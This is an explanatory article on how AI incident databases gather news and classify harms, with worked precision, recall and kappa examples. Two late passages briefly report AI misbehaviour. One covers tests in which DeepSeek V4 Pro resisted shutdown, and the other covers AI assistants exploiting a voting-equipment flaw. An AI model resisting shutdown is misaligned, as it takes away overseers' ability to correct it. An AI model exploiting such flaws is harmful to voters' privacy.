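# Automated monitoring of AI harms from news and public text

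## What AI incident monitors count and why they rely on the news

An AI incident monitor is a public record of harms involving artificial intelligence (AI), such as a self-driving car crash or a fraud committed with a cloned voice. It draws mostly on news articles, with some court filings, research papers and social media posts. Volunteers and editors assemble some of these records by hand. Others rely on language models, AI systems that read and write text, to find relevant articles, check whether each describes a real harm, merge articles about the same event and attach labels. Researchers and officials use the resulting counts to work out which harms are growing, so the reliability of their conclusions depends on how well each step works.

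### From a flooded road to a database entry

On 20 April 2026, a driverless taxi owned by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, came to a flooded road near Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, during heavy rain. Its software detected the water, slowed the car and drove on. The flood carried the car into the creek. Nobody was inside and nobody was hurt.

The first coverage gave few details. FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* relied on a statement from Waymo, which confirmed the loss, had suspended service in the city and was still trying to recover the car. The station's only line on timing can be read as placing the flood on a Tuesday, but 20 April was a Monday. More articles appeared three weeks later, when Waymo recalled its fleet's software. Navarro and Clayton (2026), in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after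 flooding incident in San Antonio*, described the April flood as the reason for the recall. On the same day, The Washington Times (2026) added that the road had a 40 mph limit and that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, citing a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

The AI Incident Database recorded all of this as a single entry, *Incident 1544*. A careless reader of the same articles could have counted three events: a lost car, a suspended service and a recall. The database's editors dated the entry to the flood, not to any article, and wrote a one-paragraph description that includes the word "reportedly" and lists the recall as a consequence. The entry has three reports attached. Its number comes shortly after that of an entry created on 18 June, so it probably appeared about two months after the car went into the creek.

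### Incident, hazard, near miss and report

Whether the flood belongs in a database at all depends on a definition. The most widely used one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four classes of harm:

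- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The San Antonio flood counts as an incident under the fourth class because the car itself was property.

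The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines incidents more broadly. Its current handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources assert without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, they use a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

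An event counts as "near harm", or a near miss, if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system interrupted it. A robot thrashing about until a worker cuts the power is an example. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because the safeguard is part of the system. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident either. The AIID files such cases as "issues", its rough equivalent of hazards.

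A case involving a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, shows how the two definitions differ. On 26 August 2025 the robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*. Zoox later recalled the software in 332 vehicles. No collision was reported, but the AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1539* (2026). Under the OECD's wording it is at most a hazard. Whether it counts as an incident is arguable even under the AIID's definition, because the entry mentions no outside factor that averted a crash.

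Software can apply written definitions loosely. The OECD's own monitor labelled as an incident another Waymo recall, over cars that drove into closed freeway construction zones. The machine-written reason in OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) is that "harm or risk of harm" had occurred or was imminent, but the OECD elsewhere calls risk of harm a hazard. The monitor applies the hazard label loosely too. The hazards among the 10 November 2026 entries in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include an official's forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, though this involved no near miss.

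A report is a single article, filing or post about an incident. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the AIID's totals for March 2026 as 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident. A count of reports therefore measures press attention as much as harm. From here on, "incident" without a qualifier has the OECD's meaning of actual harm.

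### The main collections

The AIID opened in November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database and relies on people to submit material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they come across, and some run keyword alerts. Human editors then decide what becomes an entry.

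Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database held over 750 incidents. By spring 2026 it held 1,460, and in mid-November the newest entry on its front page was numbered 1828, though the numbering can run ahead of the true total because editors retire duplicates. That growth partly depends on what the editors are curious about. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that a cluster of entries from Kosovo arose because he worked backwards through local coverage, and he warns against reading such clusters as rates of harm.

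Software adds the entries to the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it in spring 2026. The total was about 18,935 when the newest entries dated from 10 November, and the OECD's page showed about 19,051 four days later. The OECD's methodology page gives two rates of growth, around 10 and 30 new entries a day. The November totals fit the higher rate, since they rose by about 116 in four days, or 29 a day.

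AIM has a higher count than the AIID, but the difference doesn't measure how much more harm it has found. More than a third of AIM's spring entries were hazards, and Mengesha and colleagues report that it contains many more duplicates than the AIID and more composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or many cases instead of one event.

Two other monitors are often cited. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, kept by an initiative of the same name, takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the repository's definition covers a sudden public event that "causes or potentially causes harm", which is closer to the AIID's definition than to the OECD's. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its incidents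 from the AIID. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models read the AIID's reports and sort them under five taxonomies, or fixed sets of categories. Agreement between the tracker and the AIID therefore does not independently confirm either.

### Why the news

Other industries learn about accidents from compulsory reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that reporting duties for AI are narrow and that most of the resulting reports are not public. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only the most serious events and a handful of leading developers, again without public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting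 duty specific to AI, though Australia's prime minister has since announced a regulator that would impose one.

Road vehicles are a partial exception because older car-safety law makes recall filings public, which is how the details of the San Antonio flood came out. For most other harms, a journalist, a litigant or a victim has to write something down first. At AIM's launch, the OECD called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg", and those incidents skew towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

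### The steps of a monitor

Every monitor has to collect text, detect the items that report a harm, group reports of the same event, label each event and count the events. AIM's software does this daily.

AIM collects from Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into a "news event". AIM takes the news events tagged with AI-related concepts such as "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look unrelated, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles can replace the news event's label.

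Another model reads three articles from different outlets and writes labels such as title, country, type of harm and severity. The software groups events last. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that similar texts lie close together. It then finds the ten nearest existing entries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. An AIID editor instead searches for an existing record before writing a new one.

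AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The recall stories appeared 23 days after the car was lost in the flood, so AIM could count the same incident twice.

The unit of counting matters because incidents vary greatly in scale. The AIID counts the empty Waymo as one incident, the same as a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

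### How to measure accuracy

Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 news events are incidents, and a model flags 25 events, 15 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged events that are incidents, is 15 of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of incidents that it flags, is 15 of 20, or 75%. Low precision inflates the count and low recall reduces it, so the total can be right even when the list includes false incidents and omits real ones.

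A monitor's overall recall is the product of the recall at each step. If collection picks up 80% of the incidents in the press and detection recognises 75% of those, the monitor finds 60% of the incidents in the press. These percentages don't include harms that nobody wrote about.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

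In the example, the F1 score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which matters when incidents are rare. A model that flagged all 1,000 events would have perfect recall and 2% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.51, but the F1 score would be only 0.04. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead, because a model that flagged nothing would be right 980 times out of 1,000 despite missing every incident.

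All these measures presuppose an answer key, and people have to write it. Cohen's kappa measures how well two of them agree beyond what chance would produce. Say two readers each mark 30 of 100 articles as incidents. They agree on 20 incidents and on 60 articles that are not, so they agree 80% of the time. But two readers who marked 30% of articles at random would both say yes 9% of the time and both say no 49% of the time, which already makes 58%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

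kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means full agreement. By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Experts do not always agree on how to classify an incident. When MIT had two reviewers classify the same ten AIID incidents, their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but if two careful reviewers differ this much over how bad a harm was, some of a model's apparent errors on severity will reflect disagreement among people.

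## Collecting articles, papers and other public text

A monitor can classify only the text it collects. AIM uses a commercial news feed, other projects search news archives for keywords, and the AIID depends on people submitting what they find. Each method misses different harms, and all of them handle news better than research papers or court records.

### The commercial news feed

AIM receives only the news events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, and one concept can cover several wordings. OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on AIM's method before November 2024, describes a tool, Wikifier, that links phrases in an article to known entities. If the tags work similarly, an article about a "robotaxi" can have the tag "self-driving car" without containing those words.

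The size of the feed is unclear because published figures conflict. The OECD's methodology page gives 150,000 articles a day, but its launch announcement gave 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. *Discover the Power of newsAPI.ai* (Kappus, 2024), a post on Event Registry's own site, gives over 150,000 publishers in more than 60 languages. AIM may receive only part of the feed, or somebody may have confused publishers with articles.

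AIM's language coverage is also unclear. The OECD's older note refers to 150,000 English articles a day, and the current methodology page doesn't mention languages. But the entries that AIM dated 28 November 2026 include one about a man in Vietnam's Phú Thọ province who used ChatGPT to fake images of a neighbour, and another about a German state ombudsman's office struggling with AI-written complaints. Such local stories suggest that AIM now collects articles in Vietnamese and German, though English-language media could also have carried the stories.

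AIM's filter depends on the tags, so it can miss a harm that nobody described as AI. In February 2026 an Amazon delivery van got stuck on tidal mudflats in Essex after its GPS sent it along an ancient path called the Broomway. The AIID has an entry for this, listed by Atherton, because a person decided the navigation system counted as AI. A reporter would more naturally write "GPS" than "artificial intelligence", and an event without an AI tag never reaches AIM's language models. The OECD's older note treats even a simple statistical credit-scoring system as AI, but a story about people whom a bank wrongly refused a loan may not use the term.

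Automated monitoring can also miss local and paywalled reporting. The OECD describes AIM's sources as "reputable international news outlets", but its methodology page doesn't list them, explain how the feed treats paywalls or give a minimum number of articles for a news event. It's therefore unclear whether AIM would include a harm that one small paper covered once. Samples that researchers assemble themselves can have similar gaps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of coverage in six countries, excluded outlets that require a paid subscription and focused mainly on articles in English.

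AIM also handles late coverage badly. It has a four-day limit on adding articles, and it writes an entry's summary when it creates the entry. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years later, as coverage shifts from first reports to analysis. An official finding about the cause usually comes late, so the summary is likely to lack it.

### Keyword search

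The largest published example of keyword search is *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Software extracts the main keywords from each article and compares them with a list of more than 100 AI terms, including names of products and models. It keeps any article with at least one match. A language model then decides whether each remaining article describes an AI risk and whether it reports a specific event.

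The keyword step discards most articles. RiskNet started with 674 million English articles from 2022 to 2025, collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies public web pages. The keyword list kept 2.3 million of them, or about one in 290. The language model found an AI risk in 390,000 of those and a specific event in about 80,000.

An article that mentions AI can still fail the keyword test. The software compares only the article's main keywords with its list, so a long story about a wrongful arrest that mentions facial recognition once might not match. The list also needs constant updating, since a new chatbot's name won't match until someone adds it.

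Zhang and colleagues describe RiskNet as multilingual, but the news archives they searched are in English or Chinese. Other languages come mainly from the AIID and AIAAIC records that RiskNet imports. About two-thirds of its event reports come from a single commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. The vendor had already selected those articles, and the paper doesn't report how many the vendor rejected or why. Archives of public web pages also tend to lack the full text of paywalled stories. Keyword search handles late coverage better than AIM because it covers several years at once, so it can find a recall or a verdict long after the event if the article uses an AI term.

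### Submissions from volunteers

By spring 2026 the AIID's 123 named contributors had made an average of 40 submissions each, and anonymous contributors had added another 934. A few people make most of the submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined a March 2025 copy of the database and found that a handful of submitters had sent in hundreds of reports each, while most had sent one. The most active were current or former editors. The number of named contributors has also grown more slowly than the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counted 96 in 2024, when the database was about half its spring 2026 size.

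Unlike a tag or a keyword list, people can recognise an AI system behind the word "GPS", submit a story from a newspaper they pay for, or add a court judgment years after the event. But they have to come across the story first, usually in their ordinary reading. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AIID's top sources were American and European newspapers. In the AIAAIC Repository, which also takes public submissions, three countries accounted for 60% of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and other organisations that use AI.

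Some AIID contributors use machine translation or language models to cover other languages, and a deliberate search can find many cases the database has missed. In early 2026 Atherton, an AIID editor, searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. The new entries included a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić and three more Croatian cases from August to October 2024, all of which had been missing for over a year. A country may have few entries only because nobody has searched its press.

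### Research papers, audits and case reports

News stories about AI harm usually start with a victim, a lawsuit or a strange event, but researchers can find harms that no victim could notice by testing the system itself. A person whose job application an algorithm rejects can't see how it treated everyone else, but auditors can submit matched applications and measure the difference in results. The AIID contains some findings of this sort, including one entry on gender bias in Google Translate and another on YouTube recommendations that allegedly showed election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election result.

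An AI Incident Database (AIID) entry from February 2026 describes an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert that might have led to a dialysis patient receiving inappropriate intravenous fluids if a clinician had not intervened. The entry shows that the tool can fail, but not how often. A hospital study could calculate an error rate by comparing thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients. A doctor's published case report is closer to a news story because it describes one patient, but it normally doesn't identify the patient, so an editor may be unable to tell whether a newspaper has covered the same case.

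Research can also detect harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event. Repeated surveys of the same children might reveal both.

These findings are hard to file as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. The tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm was first used, and the harm had no obvious end, since some children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one for each family. The AIID has proposed filing near-identical repeats as "variants" of a known incident. This helps when the cases are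 separate, but not when the harm is visible only as a statistic. RiskNet's rules exclude many research findings, because a report counts as an event only if it names an actor, an AI system, a type of incident and either a time or a place.

A database that includes aggregate findings can produce strange totals. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The model found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite narratives. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two of the composite narratives, a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of harmful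 chatbot personas. Both are useful evidence, but adding them to a count of individual cases makes the total almost meaningless.

The AIID accepts academic articles, although most of its submissions are news. AIM includes research only when the press covers it. For example, an AIM entry from late November 2026, labelled a hazard, reports tests by Concordia AI in which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted being shut down in up to 40% of trials. The OECD's published plans for new sources don't mention research.

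Software that mines the research literature for AI harms appears to be rare. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, a system from IBM Research. Unlike a monitor, it starts from a possible risk and then looks for evidence. A user supplies a planned use of AI and a type of risk, such as unfair discrimination in a car's voice controls. The system breaks the claim that this risk applies into smaller claims, searches the web for papers, policy documents and industry reports, and estimates whether they support each one. It produces a "risk card" with sources instead of a list of events.

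Tirupathi and colleagues tested the system on 200 anonymised AIID cases and 120 invented pairs in which the risk did not apply. It recognised 196 of the real risks but also found a risk in 33 of the invented pairs, for an F1 score of 0.91. One error involved an AIID case in which the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. Given an anonymous version of the case, the system found papers describing accurate house-price models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. Papers are difficult to use for finding harm because they often report how well a method worked on test data, which may be a poor guide to how it performs in a business. The system also treats missing evidence as contradiction, so it handles a harm that nobody has studied as if it didn't exist.

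### Court rulings and regulators' decisions

Official documents often contain details that news stories leave out. Richards and colleagues cite an analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The analysis identified 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to company culture, largely because regulators had published their investigations. Most incidents in the AIID have no such documents. Where legal papers exist, they need careful reading because a complaint contains one side's allegations, and the court's findings may come years later in a judgment.

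The AIID accepts legal filings. The OECD plans to add court rulings and supervisory authorities' decisions to AIM "wherever they exist", along with an open submission process. For now, court cases reach AIM through the press, so one entry can cover many cases. An entry from November 2026 covers at least 25 UK court cases in which someone submitted documents with AI-generated false references. A feed of judgments could have produced a separate entry for each. Adding court records will therefore raise AIM's count even if courts see no more AI cases than before, which could mislead readers unless the OECD marks which entries came from the new source.

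### Why later accuracy figures miss these losses

Zhang and colleagues tested RiskNet's language model on 2,000 AI-related articles labeled by three people. The model identified the articles describing an AI risk with 95.5% precision and 97.2% recall. The recall figure doesn't account for harm stories that the keyword list missed, because the sample didn't include them.

The researchers tested the keyword list separately on 9,561 articles from the AIID and AIAAIC, and it kept 9,138, a recall of 95.6%. Somebody had already recognised these articles as being about AI or a similar technology, so they are likely to contain AI terms more often than harm stories in general. The true recall is therefore probably lower.

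How much lower recall is depends on how many of the roughly 672 million English articles that RiskNet discarded described an AI risk. If one in 10,000 did, RiskNet would have missed about 67,000 articles and found 390,000, for a recall of about 85%. If one in 1,000 did, it would have missed more articles than it found, and recall would drop to 37%. The language model's published precision and recall would be the same in both cases. AIM has the same problem because its test covers only events with AI tags.

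The direct remedy is to read a random sample of the discarded articles, but this is slow when harms are rare. If one discarded article in 10,000 reports a harm, a person would have to read 10,000 of them to expect to find one. Sampling only the discarded articles that contain words like "algorithm" or "automated" would be faster, but it would miss articles that use none of the words the tester thought of.

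The size of the loss can also change from year to year. If reporters start writing "AI" where they once wrote "software", a keyword search will find more articles about the same number of harms.

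## Deciding whether a text reports an AI harm

Most texts that a monitor collects mention AI without reporting any harm. Articles about product launches, speeches and research results all pass a tag or keyword filter. The detection step must then pick out the few stories in which an AI system injured somebody, cost them money or violated their rights.

### How AIM sorts its events

AIM's small filtering model and its larger classifying model both read Event Registry's short summary of each news event. According to the OECD's methodology page, the filtering model is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the classifying model is GPT-4o.

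The models then classify the articles themselves, and the majority label can overrule the label based on the summary. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident but then classify two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If they classify no article as an incident or a hazard, the event becomes "unrelated".

This vote can correct a misleading summary. "Robot runs amok near school" might suggest an incident when the articles show that nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. But the majority can be wrong. Suppose two early articles report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a third reports that a man followed it and fell ill. The vote would classify this as a hazard, although the most complete article describes an incident. Outlets also reprint agency stories, so three votes may all come from one journalist's account. The OECD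 doesn't explain how the software breaks ties, or whether a single incident article can outvote two unrelated ones.

In early December 2026 the methodology page still named GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, both released in 2024 and now far behind the best models. The page may be out of date, because it lists three classes, while the machine-written reasons attached to the OECD's September 2026 entries also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The instructions have apparently changed since the page was written, and the models may have changed too.

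### Why rare events are hard to detect

AIM analyses about 1,000 events a day, and few of them are incidents. Suppose that 10 are real, and that a filter recognises 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average it will flag 9.5 real incidents and 19.8 of the 990 other events:

precision = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

About two-thirds of the flagged events are false alarms, even though the filter gives the right verdict on 98% of all events.

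A second pass greatly improves precision if its errors are independent of the first pass's errors. A second model with the same error rates would keep 9.0 of the 9.5 real incidents and only 0.4 of the 19.8 false alarms. Precision would rise to 96%, while recall would fall from 95% to 90%. But two models from the same company reading the same summary don't make independent errors. If the summary omits that a crash happened in a simulator, both models will probably treat the crash as real.

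The result also depends on how many real incidents there are to find. The OECD's two figures for AIM's daily additions, 10 and 30, include hazards and false alarms, so neither is the true number of incidents. Still, they give a plausible range for the calculation:

| Real incidents per 1,000 events | Precision after one pass | After a second pass that removes half the false alarms | After an independent second pass |
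|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 48% | 96% |
| 30 | 60% | 74% | 99% |

AIM's check of the articles probably improves precision more than its second reading of the summary does, because the articles contain new evidence. The check improves recall less, because if the summary omits the harm, the small model may discard the event before any model reads the articles.

### An early test on software failures

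The problem is older than AI incident monitoring. *FAIL* (Anandayuvaraj and Tewari, 2024) describes a Purdue University system that finds software failures in the news. The system searched Google News for 13 phrases, such as "software bug" and "software crash", in articles published by 11 outlets between 2010 and 2022. It then used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to check whether each article reported a failure and had enough detail to analyse. Finally, it merged articles about the same failure and wrote a report on each failure.

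The search found 137,427 articles, and the software retrieved the text of 121,941. About 5% of those passed the relevance check, and 4,184 also passed the check for detail. Those 4,184 articles described 2,457 separate failures. The run cost $590, or about 25 cents per failure. By comparison, an earlier study of 3,977 software problems in the news reportedly took 1,000 hours of human work.

To test the system, two students spent about 320 hours doing each step by hand, including a full analysis of 31 failures. The system extracted 90% of the facts they had found. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on V-measure, which compares the system's grouping of articles with the correct grouping. For the relevance check, the students labelled 76 articles that the researchers had not used to write the instructions. GPT-3.5 recognised all 50 articles about failures but accepted 11 of the 26 irrelevant ones. Its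 precision was 82% and its recall 100%, for an F1 score of 90%.

The precision figure is more trustworthy than the recall figure. Anandayuvaraj and Tewari chose test articles partly by how the system had classified them, because a random sample would have contained very few failures. As a result, two-thirds of the test articles were relevant, compared with about 5% in the full run. The precision comes from 61 articles that the system had accepted, so it may be roughly right for the other articles it accepted. But the perfect recall rests on only 15 rejected articles, too few to rule out that 1% or even 5% of the roughly 115,000 articles rejected in the full run reported a failure. At 1%, the system would have missed about 1,150 relevant articles and found about 5,300, for a recall of 82%. At 5%, recall would have been below 50%.

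The check for detail also loses real failures. It removed more than a third of the articles that had passed the relevance check, and in the test it rejected 6 of the 45 articles that the students considered detailed enough. A failure that the press covered only briefly could therefore be missing from the results.

### Tests with newer systems

RiskNet is the closest recent test of detecting AI harms. Its model did well at recognising articles about AI risk, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the harder task of telling concrete events from discussion. Two people labelled 2,000 AI news reports, and a third settled their disagreements. Only 193 reports described a specific event, 407 discussed risks in general, and 1,400 were unrelated to risk.

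The system was 93% accurate overall but did less well on events, with 90% precision and 76% recall. It missed 46 of the 193 events. Judging by the published scores, it put most of these in the discussion class. Under RiskNet's strict definition of an event, a vaguely reported harm can look like commentary. The researchers accepted the lower recall because false events would have caused problems later, when the software groups reports.

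Events made up nearly 10% of that sample, far more than AIM's 1% to 3%. The system wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the reports that were not events. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 46% if 1% of reports were events and 73% if 3% were. The two projects define events differently, so these numbers are only a rough guide to AIM, but a precision of 90% means little unless the share of real cases in the test is also known.

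*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026) tested GPT-4o, the larger of the two models that the OECD names, in a related field. The study compared the model's labels with human ones on 224 articles from university newspapers, 19 of which described an antisemitic incident. Recall was considerably higher than precision in nearly all categories. The model also flagged 364 of 5,275 articles that mentioned Jews, Israel or Palestine. The researchers suggest using it as a first filter and having human experts review whatever it flags, a step that AIM's published method does not include.

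Human reviewers disagree as well. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a small 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to judge whether incidents in a database matched a given question. On injuries involving self-driving vehicles, average agreement (kappa) was 0.69 between the model and the people, but 0.56 among the people. There were at most six pairs of human raters per topic, so this doesn't show that the model is better than a person.

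Tests of newer models tend to skip the detection step. MIT, for instance, tested how well eight models label incidents that the AIID had already accepted. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well one of the strongest current models picks AI incidents out of a raw news feed. Such a model would probably misread fewer articles than GPT-4o does, but how many fewer is unknown.

### How accurate is AIM?

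The OECD seems to have published accuracy figures for AIM's detection step only for the software it used before November 2024. That software analyzed one sentence at a time, picking out pairs of names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and estimating whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. The OECD reports a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%.

The test set contained 245 incidents and 94 other examples, so 72% were incidents. The published figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 others, or 29%. Its developers deliberately chose non-incidents that resembled incidents, so ordinary AI news would surely have caused fewer false alarms. But the test doesn't show how many fewer, so it can't be used to estimate precision on a normal day's news, even for the old method.

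*Whose Risks Count?* provides an indirect check on the current entries. It used a language model to re-read AIM's event summaries and keep only those in which an AI system had played a part in harm that had occurred. The instructions excluded spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures unless the summary described AI as part of how they worked. The model also had to quote the words that supported its verdict, which makes an invented reason easier to spot.

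After this screening and the merging of duplicates, *Whose Risks Count?* kept 6,129 incidents from the roughly 17,600 entries then in AIM. Many of the removed entries were properly labelled hazards, some were duplicates, and others covered incidents that the study had already taken from the AIID or AIAAIC, so the difference is not an error rate. AIM's total would still be far too high as a count of separate harms. The paper's human check used 100 incidents that had already passed the screening, so it doesn't measure how often the screening was wrong.

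Measuring AIM's precision directly would take little work. Two people could estimate the share of correct labels to within about seven percentage points by reading the articles behind 200 randomly chosen incidents. Measuring recall is much harder because it requires searching the discarded events.

### Warnings and opinions recorded as hazards

The OECD's AIM feed shows what kinds of error to expect. Its 20 newest entries in mid-September 2026 included nine hazards, none of which described a specific near miss. One was an appeal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for urgent regulation of AI. Another was a letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, about AI's effect on their subject. Two more seem to cover the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Later, on 1 December, the newest entry was a warning of a possible global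 collapse in asset prices.

The reason attached to the Türk entry describes the article as "primarily a call for urgent regulation", but the entry is still labeled a hazard. This is partly because the OECD's definition of a hazard includes a "circumstance" that could plausibly lead to harm. The existence of powerful AI is arguably such a circumstance, so almost any credible warning about it can qualify. A stricter rule could require a particular system to have done something dangerous at a particular time. Such a rule could affect many texts, since the human labelers in RiskNet's test found about two discussions of risk for every concrete event.

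AIM had this problem before it used language models. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that in August 2024 AIM marked 25% of its entries as a "future threat". Among US entries affecting workers, the share was 35%, and in arts and entertainment it was 70%. Ledford concludes that such records depend on how journalists frame their evidence. Forecasts of job losses make news repeatedly, whether or not anyone has lost a job. AIM's hazard count is therefore closer to a measure of public worry than to a count of dangerous events.

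### Laboratory tests read as real events

In September 2026 researchers showed that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters with their ballots. AIM recorded this as an incident on the grounds that the harm "is realized as the vulnerability has been demonstrated and can be exploited". Unless the researchers exposed real voters' choices, they only showed that the harm was possible, and the case should be labeled a hazard. AIM labeled Concordia AI's tests of whether a model would resist being shut down as a hazard, so it doesn't treat tests consistently.

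A rule that excluded every test would also be wrong. A biased result from a commercial product can be good evidence that the product treats its users unfairly. *Whose Risks Count?* includes a study in which speech recognition systems from five companies made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The researchers ran the systems themselves, but the companies were already selling them. A test can also cause damage directly if the system reaches something outside the test. The useful distinction is whether anyone outside the experiment was harmed, which a short news summary may omit.

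### Allegations read as facts

News reports often describe what one side claims. In one of AIM's September entries, 14 political parties in Bosnia and Herzegovina accused a rival party, the SDA, of spreading deepfakes of the candidate they supported. The OECD's entry first attributes this claim to the accusers, but its next sentence states as fact that the AI-generated content misled the public. The explanation for the incident label also presents the use of AI as fact. The accusation may well be true, but the entry gives no independent support for it, and politicians sometimes dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

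Lawsuits raise the same difficulty. Another entry covers Iowa's plans for $126 million from a settlement with Meta over claims that addictive features on its platforms harmed children's mental health. AIM's stated reason is that the lawsuit and settlement "recognize this harm". But companies often settle without admitting the claims against them, so a settlement doesn't normally recognize a harm.

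Excluding allegations would leave out many serious cases for years, until a court ruled on them. The AIID includes such cases and marks them as alleged. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a harm alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation as a reported harm. Either policy can work if readers can tell claims from findings. AIM's entries have fields for the industry, the type of harm and the system's task, but none that shows whether the harm is alleged, admitted or proven.

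### AI blamed or overlooked

Detecting an AI harm also requires judging whether AI caused it, and journalists often leave AI's role unclear. AIM lists the case of a San Jose police officer who looked up a domestic violence victim's location in a licence-plate database and passed it to his cousin, her alleged abuser. The cameras that supply the database use AI to read the plates, but a person misused the data. Under the AIID's but-for test, an editor would ask whether the officer could have found her as easily without the system. AIM's model called the database an "AI-enabled" system and treated its link to the harm as direct.

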